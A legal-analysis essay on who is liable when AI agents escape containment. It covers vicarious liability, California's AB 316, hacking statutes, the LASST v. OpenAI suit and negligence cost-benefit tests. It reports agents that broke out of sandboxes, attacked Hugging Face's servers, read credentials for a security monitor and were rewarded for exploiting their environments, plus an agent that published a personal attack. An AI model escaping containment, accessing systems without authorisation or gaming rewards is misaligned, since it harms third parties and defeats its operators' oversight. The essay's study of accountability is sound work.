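In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival omnibus and damaged it. His employer had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct other omnibuses. The company was still liable because the driver was competing for passengers on its behalf, and so was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. Mr Justice Willes thought the law would be futile if an employer could escape liability by giving an employee secret instructions. He also noted that victims could recover practically nothing from the drivers.

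The opposing rule comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a cart knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London. The cart's owner claimed it had no reason to be there. Baron Parke told the jury that the owner was liable if his servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if the servant was on "a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian, but the frolic exception became the best-known defence for later employers.

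In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The auditor had access to the data for his work, but the court held that in publishing it he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business. US law has a similar rule. Under section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an employee's act falls outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

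OpenAI's agents resemble the omnibus driver more than the auditor, because they used forbidden means to pursue their assigned task. OpenAI had told them to pass a test, and they attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to pass it, whether they were looking for solutions or for clues about the scorer. A court might still find the means too remote from the work. If an employer sent a trainee to take a professional examination and the trainee burgled the examiners' office, an English judge could doubt that the burglary was closely connected with sitting the examination. The US test is easier for the victim to meet here, because the trainee was at least partly serving the employer's purpose.

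An operator could also argue that the sandbox set the limits of the agent's job. English judges have long distinguished orders about how to do the work from orders that limit what the work is. If an engineer tells an agent to repair code inside a container, perhaps anything outside the container is outside the task. But if this argument worked for every sandbox, the omnibus company could have won by rewording its instructions to say that racing was not part of a driver's job.

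Yao reaches a different result for what *Acting with AI* calls autonomous drift, in which an agent changes its own intermediate goals or takes steps that nobody has vetted. Yao compares drift to a frolic, so on this view the user's vicarious liability ends and the developer instead faces strict product liability for supplying a system that could depart from the shared plan without checking back.

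Yao's instructions for sorting real cases are narrower than that description of drift, which on its own would cover almost any escape. Under them, a court should take the specific harmful step and check the logs for whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connects that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, such as affecting a third party, without confirmation. If the chain is intact, the step is an unauthorised means to an authorised end, and the control test applies. Only a new goal that no human had seen counts as a frolic.

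The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not be a frolic under these instructions, since the agents' written reasoning connects it to the test. The logistics company's agent would likewise still be acting within the scope of its job if it broke out to fetch a missing component. If it began mining cryptocurrency for an unknown account, the mining would have no such connection to its job.

A single incident can also change category as it unfolds. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer's project rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, submit code and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the post. Yao classifies the delegation as ordinary, the hostile content as drift, and the publication as a failure to require confirmation.

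One weakness of comparing an AI agent's act to an employee's frolic is that the agent has no private business. The law excuses an employer when an employee is pursuing their own ends, such as visiting a friend or settling a grudge. An agent's odd behaviour comes from the task, its training or text it has read, and the operator or developer had some influence over most of that. The closest thing to an outside purpose is prompt injection, which turns the agent to an attacker's ends, but that is more like the theft of a van. The van's owner is not vicariously liable for the thief's driving, though the victim may still allege that the owner carelessly left the keys in it.

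### California's bar on the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule covers operators as well as developers. The legislature passed it in 2025 as AB 316, and it has been section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code since 1 January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presented her bill as a way to keep accountability in place as the technology evolves.

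*Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a California Assembly analysis, called the bill largely preemptive and noted that no court had tested the defence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), also knew of no defendant who had used it successfully, but found one attempt in Canada. An Air Canada chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The decision does not establish vicarious liability for software, because the tribunal found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

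AB 316 does not establish strict liability. Section 1714.46 expressly allows any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. TechNet, an association of technology executives, complained that the bill would create strict liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI system. Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 addressed most of that complaint by clarifying which defences remain.

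The Assembly's analysts considered a hypothetical company that skips recommended safety checks on navigation software for self-driving cars. At an unmarked road closure, the software makes a car accelerate, and the car hits a pedestrian. The analysts concluded that under AB 316 the pedestrian would succeed if they proved flaws in design or testing, whatever the AI had "decided". If the company had tested the software properly, a negligence claim could fail because there was no breach, and AB 316 would not change that.

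If its agent escaped, the logistics company could tell a jury that nobody knew of the flaw in its package server, that it had closed every other route, and that a reasonable operator would not have foreseen the attack. It would be barred from arguing that the agent chose to attack and that this choice alone relieves the company of liability. Much of the same evidence would support both the permitted arguments and the forbidden one, so judges will have to separate them, and no known ruling has yet shown how.

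Yao's frolic argument could meet the same obstacle in California. An operator that says "the agent had left its task" comes close to saying that the agent caused the harm autonomously. The operator might answer that it is denying the claimant has proved that the act was part of the job, as vicarious liability requires, and is not raising a defence. The wording of section 1714.46 does not settle whether this argument counts as a defence.

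### Hacking laws and the question of knowledge

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in the United States and Britain, and US law lets some victims sue over it. Carelessness alone is not enough to violate the main statutes.

| Statute | Required state of mind | Who may sue under it |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | For most intrusion offences, intentional access without authorisation; for one damage offence, knowingly sending code or commands and intending the damage | Anyone who suffers damage or loss, if a further condition is met, most often losses of at least $5,000 in a year |
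| California Penal Code, section 502 | For the basic offence, knowingly accessing a computer, or causing access to it, without permission | The owner or lessee of the computer or data, if the violation caused them damage or loss |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 1 | Intent to secure access to a program or data, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised | Nobody; the Act creates crimes but no claim for compensation |

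The federal act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim cannot easily treat a badly built sandbox as hacking. The UK act has a separate offence of impairing a computer. Recklessness about the damage can be enough for that offence, but the offender must still know that the act is unauthorised.

An operator that orders an agent to break into a competitor's server has the necessary intent, and the agent is its tool. If an operator discovers its agent inside a stranger's system and lets it continue, the operator has knowledge of the access from that moment. The case is harder when an agent escapes and no human at the operator knows of the access. The only record of anything like knowledge may then be the agent's own written reasoning.

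Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", according to the outside review by Wijk and colleagues, as quoted in LASST's complaint. If an employee had written that in the course of the job, a US court would often treat the company as knowing it. The law has no settled way to do the same with text that software produces, because there is no person whose knowledge it could attribute to the company. Ayres and Balkin's proposed presumption would fill this gap, but it would also treat an undetected malfunction as a knowing crime, and courts usually read criminal statutes more cautiously than that.

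A claimant can instead try to prove wilful blindness, which courts often treat as equal to knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said that the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The ruling shows how much a claimant may have to prove, although it does not bind California courts interpreting the state's Penal Code.

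The hacking laws are thus of little use against an operator whose careful precautions failed without its knowledge, and they may not reach a careless operator either. It is easy to make a negligence claim against an operator that never looks at its logs, but that operator may know less about its agent's intrusions than a competitor with excellent monitoring. The competitor would be at greater risk under the hacking laws only if it saw the intrusion and failed to stop it.

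### LASST v. OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court, asking it to apply one of these statutes to an AI agent's escape. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case brought to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

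Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists three violations of section 502 that LASST alleges against OpenAI: knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission; taking or using data from them; and introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code such as a virus. LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused that access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

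The first allegation depends on treating the agents' reasoning as OpenAI's knowledge. LASST cites section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents, and argues that the company is responsible as both developer and deployer. But section 1714.46 only removes a defence, so LASST must still prove OpenAI's knowledge.

The second allegation needs evidence about people, and LASST can use facts that OpenAI has admitted. By about 26 May, a team had noticed that agents had broken the rules by reaching the internet, and on-call staff let the June test continue after an alert. According to Business Today in *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST also points out that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, and alleges that the company failed to supervise the agents carefully afterwards.

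These facts fit a claim of negligence better than one of wilful blindness. Knowing that agents have reached the internet is different from knowing that they will enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI also replaced the vulnerable service and blocked the known route before it resumed testing on 7 July, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate effort not to find out. This assessment would change if internal documents showed that staff already knew in June about the agents' earlier use of strangers' Hugging Face accounts.

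LASST brings its whole case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair business practices as well as unlawful ones. LASST also argues that it is fundamentally unfair for OpenAI to make others bear the harms of its unsafe decisions. That claim does not require a hacking offence, so it could survive even if the judge found no knowing access.

The same law gives LASST a way to sue. Only owners and lessees of the affected computers or data can sue under Section 502, and LASST told reporters that, as far as it knew, no autonomous agent had hacked it, according to the California Political Review. Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must instead show that they lost money or property because of the unlawful or unfair practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack,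 and that it has given three such briefings.

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, and the court held that such time can count as a loss if the organisation spent it to counter a threat to its mission and not to prepare a lawsuit. OpenAI could try to distinguish that case by arguing that briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work. It might also argue that section 1714.46 does not apply, because the section concerns AI alleged to have harmed the claimant and the agents never touched LASST's computers.

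Hugging Face would not have these difficulties, since the agents broke into its own machines, but it is not a party to the lawsuit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told reporters he decided somebody had to sue after Hugging Face indicated it would take no legal action and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy the company.

LASST is asking for injunctions and its legal fees, but not damages. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, either itself or through AI agents that it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Others would forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Whitmer told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

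The word "knowingly" would limit such an order, because OpenAI could argue that it had not disobeyed if agents escaped again without anyone at the company noticing. But a judge who adopted the phrase about AI agents would be accepting, at least for that order, that OpenAI can access a computer through its software. Neither point would decide whether a victim can recover its losses.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in response that Hugging Face was a serious incident and that the company had taken a series of actions to address it, but he called the lawsuit "completely without merit". As of late November 2026, there was no known ruling in the case and no known response from OpenAI beyond such statements to the press.

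Whitmer has since joined a broader case as one of the claimants' lawyers. On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The non-profits rely on the same statute but ask for much more. According to the Hindustan Times in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they want an order stopping the companies from developing their most advanced models further, arguing in part that the companies' practices create a public nuisance.

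## Which losses a victim can recover

An operator who carelessly causes a stranger a loss can still owe nothing in negligence, because the duty of care does not cover every kind of loss. It covers bodily injury and property damage, but only occasionally pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property.

Escaped agents have mostly cost their victims money. Hugging Face had to pay for investigation and repairs after the July attack, but there are no reports of injuries. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A negligence claim might have recovered far less, since a court could have classed much of the loss as purely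 economic.

### Why courts refuse claims for money alone

In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor's workmen carelessly cut the cable that supplied a Birmingham steel factory, which lost power for about fourteen hours. The metal in the furnace began to solidify. Staff had to draw it off, which reduced its value by £368 and cost the company a £400 profit on that batch. The company also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches it could not start. The English Court of Appeal awarded the £368 and the £400 but refused the £1,767, because that loss did not follow from damage to the company's metal. Lord Denning, one of the judges, reasoned that everyone runs the risk of a power cut and that most people put up with it or insure. If every business on the cable could sue, he thought, there would be no end of claims.

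The California Supreme Court faced the same problem on a larger scale after a gas storage facility near Los Angeles leaked for four months from October 2015. About 15,000 people moved out of the area, and local businesses lost customers. The businesses that sued did not allege injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Justice Cuéllar (2019) wrote for a unanimous court that the gas company had no duty to protect the businesses from lost income, even if its carelessness had caused the leak.

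Cuéllar could find no sensible limit on which losses to compensate. The businesses proposed a five-mile cutoff, but a shop 5.1 miles away might have lost as much as one at 4.9, and so might its suppliers and their employees. The losses had no natural end date, because the businesses claimed that trade would stay down for as long as the facility operated. He also cited earlier rulings that insurers would struggle to cover a defendant against losses of unknown size, whereas a business can estimate its own income and insure it. He called denying recovery the "least-worst rule" but conceded that it can look arbitrary, because a person with a slight injury may sue and a person facing financial ruin may not.

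Nockleby (2020), in *When Losses Are Too Big*, objects that the court could have limited claims to people in the evacuation zone and to the four months of the evacuation. New Jersey allows some claims of this kind if the defendant had reason to know that it would harm an identifiable group, but few other courts have followed it. An intrusion may have a clearer boundary than a gas leak, because logs may record which computers the agent entered. Cuéllar left room for that argument in a footnote, where he expressed no view on whether the same difficulty of drawing lines exists in cyberspace.

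Another reason for the rule is that people who do business together can divide financial risks by contract. In *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990), a man bought a new house whose foundations the local council had carelessly approved. The foundations cracked, and he sold the house for £35,000 less than it would have fetched undamaged. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council did not have to pay. It treated the loss in value caused by a defect as economic if the defect had not yet hurt anyone or damaged anything else. By this reasoning, a company that replaces a flawed package server before any agent exploits it can recover the cost from the vendor only under their contract.

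The contract argument does not fit a stranger, because a company has no chance to negotiate with an unknown operator whose agent later breaks into its server. The company's claim also raises little danger of endless lawsuits, because the agent entered a limited number of computers. But courts apply the general rule to strangers too, so a hacked company must find an exception or show that the agent damaged its property.

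California's main exception is for a "special relationship", which exists when the defendant carelessly carried out a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. The state's Supreme Court let a woman recover a lost inheritance from a notary who had prepared a will badly. It also let a restaurant recover lost income from a contractor who was late in renovating its premises, even though the landlord had hired him. English courts reach some of the same results by asking whether the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant. If the notary had used an AI agent to draft the will, the woman's claim would have been much the same. But a stranger whose computer an agent breaks into is not an intended beneficiary of the agent's work.

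LASST would face this obstacle too if it sued OpenAI for negligence, because the staff time it says it lost would be pure economic loss. It does not face the obstacle under the Unfair Competition Law.

### Whether deleted data is damaged property

If an agent wipes a server, the owner may argue that this is property damage. A claimant who proves property damage can also recover the profits lost as a result, as Spartan Steel did for its spoiled batch, and those profits can be far greater than the value of the data.

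The English Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in a criminal case, *R v Whiteley* (1991). A hacker had deleted and altered files on a university network. The court held that he had damaged the disks by rearranging their magnetic particles in a way that made the disks less useful, even though the change was invisible. For later prosecutions, Parliament provided that altering a computer's contents is criminal damage only if it impairs the computer's physical condition. That provision does not govern negligence, so a claimant can still use the court's reasoning. The operator would probably cite *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), in which the same court held that nobody can physically possess a database, so a contractor could not keep a client's database as security for unpaid fees.

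American courts, often in insurance disputes, have disagreed about whether losing data counts as physical damage. In *American Guarantee v Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that computers that lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage because they no longer worked as before. In *Ward General v Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeal court held that losing a database was not a physical loss when the equipment that stored it was unharmed. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither ruling settles what a careless operator owes a stranger.

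An owner has the best case if the machine will not run until a technician repairs it or replaces a part. A claim for deleted files is less certain, and a claim for copied files is the hardest to make because the originals are unchanged. When van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a worm escaping from a test environment, they assumed it caused significant property damage. If the worm had only copied files, the company would have had a much better defence.

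The cost of investigating an intrusion raises a similar difficulty. In *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent e-mails criticising Intel to thousands of its staff. Intel sued for trespass to its computers, citing the time its staff had spent reading the messages and trying to block them. The California Supreme Court held that this was not an injury to the computers, which had worked normally throughout. Unlike Intel, Hugging Face lost control of machines to agents and had to rebuild some of them. It would still need to persuade a court that a machine is damaged if its owner can no longer trust it. The EU's new product liability directive avoids part of this dispute by listing destroyed or corrupted data as a loss in its own right.

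### People whose data the operator holds

Some courts have been more willing to protect people whose personal data a business has collected. In a case against UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital group, employees alleged that thieves had stolen the records of all 62,000 current and former staff, including bank details and social security numbers, and used them to file fraudulent tax returns. UPMC had required the data as a condition of employment and, according to the employees, stored it without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. UPMC argued that criminals had caused the harm and that the losses were purely financial.

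Justice Baer (2018), in *Dittman v. UPMC*, rejected both arguments for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. UPMC owed its employees reasonable care because it had created the risk of a breach by collecting and storing their data. The thieves' crime did not remove that duty, because the alleged weaknesses were the kind a criminal might exploit. Baer held that recovery for financial losses depends on the source of the duty. In Pennsylvania, a claimant can recover them in negligence if the general law imposes the duty, but not if the duty exists only in a contract.

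The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) called this the first decision by a state supreme court to recognise such a duty. The court assumed that the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether UPMC had been careless. Georgia's Supreme Court declined to recognise such a duty in 2019, after a state agency accidentally e-mailed out the details of people who had applied for unemployment benefits. In England, the High Court held in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) that a customer of a hacked retailer could not sue it in negligence, because data protection legislation already set the retailer's duties. That legislation provides its own right to compensation.

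If the logistics company's agent published the company's payroll, the staff would be in much the same position as UPMC's employees. The company asked for their data, knows who they are and can work out how many people a leak would affect. A stranger whose server the agent enters has entrusted nothing to the company, which may not know the stranger exists. In Pennsylvania the stranger could still rely on Baer's broader reasoning, since giving an agent a command line and a credential also creates a risk, but a court would have to extend *Dittman* well beyond its facts to accept this.

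In a state that follows *Dittman*, this distinction would make it easier for a Hugging Face user whose private data the agents copied to show that Hugging Face owed them a duty than to show that OpenAI did, even though the agents were OpenAI's.

### A wider duty for conduct that resembles a serious wrong

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls gaps like these "remedial black holes" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). In one of his examples, a careless developer releases a model that defrauds someone to keep a user's online business profitable. A human swindler would be liable for fraud, but the model is not a legal person, the developer intended no fraud, and ordinary negligence law does not protect the victim's money. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose escaped parrot says seemingly intelligent things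 about the market. A listener who loses money by acting on what the parrot says has no claim against the trader.

One proposal is for courts to recognise a new duty on developers. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a comparable human did them. The claimant would still have to prove carelessness, so sound precautions would remain a defence.

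The proposal could also cover hacking. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters someone's online database. The model destroys nothing, but the owner spends heavily to understand the threat and guard against it. A court could use the ban on unauthorised access in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to define what the developer had to take care to prevent.

Ramakrishnan argues that developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and that they bear a special responsibility because they made the agent and its dispositions. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who committed the fraud. The bank allegedly knew or should have known that the employee was likely to do so. The dissent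 called the loss a textbook example of pure economic loss and would have dismissed the claim.

One objection to the proposal is that fraud and hacking laws limit liability largely by requiring intent or knowledge. Ramakrishnan would keep what those laws prohibit but require only carelessness. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act excludes claims for negligent software design, but that exclusion covers only claims under the Act, so it does not forbid a new duty in tort. Even so, a cautious judge might leave such a change to Congress or a state legislature.

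Ramakrishnan takes the danger of unlimited claims seriously, particularly for a broader duty that would also protect people who had no good reason to trust what a model told them. For hacking, a court could reduce that danger by letting only the computer's owner sue, as section 502 of California's Penal Code largely does, but this would not answer the objection about intent.

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it is close to the kind of defendant Ramakrishnan has in mind, although it never released its internal research model. The logistics company is not that kind of defendant. Ramakrishnan suggests narrower duties for businesses other than developers, and many of those businesses might breach them only through gross negligence or recklessness.

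### Three victims of one escape

Suppose the logistics company's agent escapes through the package server while looking for a missing component. It breaks into the computers of a supplier that sells packaging to the company and runs a refrigerated warehouse. It copies the supplier's source code, deletes a week of orders and overwrites the software that controls the cooling. Food spoils, and the supplier closes for three days. Suppose also that the agent escaped because the logistics company was careless.

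The supplier can recover the value of its own spoiled food and the profit it would have made on it. It can reasonably argue that the cooling system, which no longer works, is also damaged property. If a court agrees, the supplier can add the cost of repair and the sales it lost because the warehouse had no cooling. The deleted orders are a weaker basis for a claim. The copied code, and the cost of finding out what the agent took, would probably count as pure economic loss. The supplier's packaging contract may also give it a claim for poor computer security, or may cap what it can recover. The supplier could also sue under the hacking statutes, but only with proof of knowledge or intent.

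A shop that could not place orders for three days has lost only sales, so in California or England it probably has no negligence claim against the logistics company. It may have a contract claim against the supplier. If the shop also owned fish in the warehouse, it could sue the logistics company for the spoiled fish, but not for the sales it lost because it could not order.

Overwriting the software also disables an alarm, and a warehouse worker breathes in ammonia leaking from the cooling system. The worker has the strongest claim because the injury is physical. The worker can recover medical costs and lost wages because they result from the injury, and does not have to show that software is property. The logistics company could argue that nobody would expect a coding agent to expose someone to ammonia. But courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so the worker would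 not have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events.

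## Reasonable care: weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk

The injured warehouse worker would still have to prove that the logistics company took less care than a sensible organisation would have. Reasonable care can't require every precaution that might have helped, because a company could always add another, such as a second firewall or an engineer on night duty. Courts decide which of the missing precautions the company should have taken largely by comparing what each would have cost with the harm it would probably have prevented.

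### The barge with nobody aboard

The best-known version of this comparison comes from a shipping accident. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay off a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its lines carelessly, and all six barges drifted away. The *Anna C* ran into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, and it sank. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon.

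The barge's owner sought compensation, and the tug companies replied that the owner shared the blame for leaving the barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand decided the point in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). He reviewed a century of rulings on unattended vessels and found no general rule. One court had blamed the owners of a schooner that broke loose in a gale with nobody aboard, even though vessels in that harbour were customarily left unattended. Hand's own court had excused an owner whose bargee left the vessel for a night when no danger was apparent.

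Hand thought the answer depended on three things: the probability that the vessel would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Under the legal test known as the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

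Hand concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours, because the January days were short, tugs were constantly moving barges about the crowded wartime harbour, and somebody was likely to do hurried work badly. The owner recovered in full for the collision, which the bargee could not have prevented, but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking. Hand thus first used the formula to reduce a victim's compensation, although he framed it as a test of an owner's liability to others.

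The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, also held that tying a barge up properly does not always excuse the bargee's absence. Similarly, a well-built container may not excuse an operator that leaves nobody to respond to alerts. But Hand accepted that a bargee must go ashore at times, and he left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. This allowance helps an operator less than a barge owner, because an AI agent keeps working after the staff have gone home.

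Courts seldom do the multiplication. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, with no mention of the formula. English judges also weigh the same factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside a ground. Batsmen had hit balls into the road only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been careless. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the Lords thought a council should have given goggles to a mechanic who could see with only one eye. He was no more likely than his colleagues to be hit by a metal splinter, but an injury to his good eye could leave him blind.

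### One precaution at a time

A negligence claim usually concerns a particular precaution that the defendant didn't take. The court compares the cost of that precaution with how much further it would have reduced the risk, given everything the defendant was already doing. The logistics company example illustrates this, and all its figures are invented.

The company already runs its agent in a container. Suppose this leaves a 2% chance each year that the agent will get out and do $4 million of damage to other people's property. The expected loss is 2% of $4 million, or $80,000 a year. This is an average, since most years would have no loss and about one year in fifty would have the full $4 million loss.

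Putting the container inside a virtual machine would cost $30,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected loss to strangers would fall by $60,000, to $20,000, so reasonable care requires the company to do it. A monitoring service, the third layer, would cost another $50,000 and cut the chance to 0.3%. The expected loss would fall by only another $8,000, so the company may decline it.

If the agent then escapes through both the container and the virtual machine, the victim may be able to show that the monitoring service would have stopped it. But the company was not careless in declining the service, so the victim cannot recover in negligence on that ground.

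Assessing the precautions together would give the wrong answer. The virtual machine and the monitoring service together cost $80,000 and save $68,000, so a court that considered only the package could excuse the company for omitting the virtual machine. A victim could also use bundling to argue that the company should have bought the monitoring service. If the service cost $35,000, the package would cost $65,000, which is less than it saves, but the service by itself would still save only $8,000.

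A year later the company replaces its agent with one that is much better at finding software flaws, and connects it to its customers' warehouses. An escape could now do $40 million of damage. With only the container and the virtual machine, the chance of that is 2.5%. The monitoring service would cut the chance to 1.5%, reducing the expected damage by $400,000. The service still costs $50,000, so leaving it out is now careless.

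| Precautions already in place | Added precaution and yearly cost | Change in yearly chance of the loss | Possible loss | Expected loss avoided | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Virtual machine, $30,000 | 2% to 0.5% | $4 million | $60,000 | Yes |
| Container and virtual machine | Monitoring service, $50,000 | 0.5% to 0.3% | $4 million | $8,000 | No |
| Container and virtual machine, with the more capable agent | Monitoring service, $50,000 | 2.5% to 1.5% | $40 million | $400,000 | Yes |

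In this example, the larger possible loss matters more than the cleverer agent. With the old agent and a possible loss of $40 million, the monitoring service would reduce the expected loss by $80,000, so reasonable care would require it. With the new agent and a possible loss of $4 million, the service would reduce the expected loss by $40,000, which is not enough to require it.

The burden of a precaution includes more than its price. Human approval slows the work, and Kolt argues that relying on it too heavily defeats the purpose of using an agent. A precaution may also deprive other people of benefits. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI partly because it accounts better than the alternatives for the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. OpenAI could argue, for example, that testing models for hacking ability helps it design safeguards for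 everyone.

OpenAI says that some tasks in its old research environment needed web pages or software packages, and that its controls balanced security against usefulness as it understood the threat at the time. This is close to a defence under the Hand formula. Whether that defence succeeded would depend on what OpenAI should have understood by 7 July, when it resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory.

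### Why the odds of failure do not simply multiply

An operator may try to prove that its agent was very unlikely to escape by multiplying the failure rates of the layers that contain it, but this works only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one layer makes failure of another no more likely. If a container and a firewall each fail 5% of the time, and independently, both fail together 0.25% of the time. If the firewall instead fails in half of the cases in which the container fails, both fail together 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. With $4 million at stake, this raises the expected loss from $10,000 to $100,000.

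It is a poor assumption that two layers of protection will fail independently when an agent is searching for weaknesses in them. An agent able to defeat the container is probably better than average at defeating the firewall too, and it may find a password for the second layer while breaking through the first. Independence is a fair assumption for some accidents, such as a lock rusting and a night watchman falling ill.

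Several of OpenAI's failures involved the same service, Artifactory. When agents broke into OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July, they could read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, Axios reports. The break-in had exposed part of the system that was supposed to detect it, though reading those credentials is not the same as switching the monitoring off. OpenAI now says one lesson is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

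Using a second AI agent to watch the first may create a similar dependence. Kolt finds this approach promising but warns that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor. If both run on the same model, a planted instruction that misleads one may well mislead the other.

The risk also grows with the number of runs. Even if two layers fail together in only one run out of 400, an operator that carries out 1,000 separate runs has about a 92% chance of at least one double failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and the agents shared what they learned. A court should therefore consider the probability of harm from the whole test, since the risk from a single agent could look negligible.

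Dependence between layers can also help a defendant. Suppose a victim complains that the logistics company had no second firewall. If a second firewall would have run the same software as the first, with the same flaw, it would have prevented little harm, and the company was probably not careless to omit it. A stronger claim would be that the company could have cheaply removed a shared weakness, for example by giving each task its own credential. The company's best evidence would be a test in which somebody tried to break through all the layers together, which would be much more convincing than multiplying failure rates from two separate vendors.

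### What makes reasonable care more demanding

The legal standard does not change as agents improve, but it requires more of an operator that knows its agent is dangerous. OpenAI chose ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, so it could hardly claim that an attack was unforeseeable. Its later investigation found that training may have encouraged such behaviour. According to Axios, agents in one training run increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and received a reward.

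If OpenAI discovered those rewards only after the attack, they do not prove what it knew in July, and a victim would have to argue that a careful developer would have looked for them earlier. The logistics company cannot examine a model's training, but it can read the developer's published test results and the news. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. From then on, a company using those models for similar work had reason to take seriously the risk that they would do the same.

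A developer that studies its model's dangers gains knowledge that a victim can later use against it, and Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Negligence law partly addresses this problem because it also considers what a defendant should have found out. But a victim will struggle to prove what a test would have revealed if nobody ran it.

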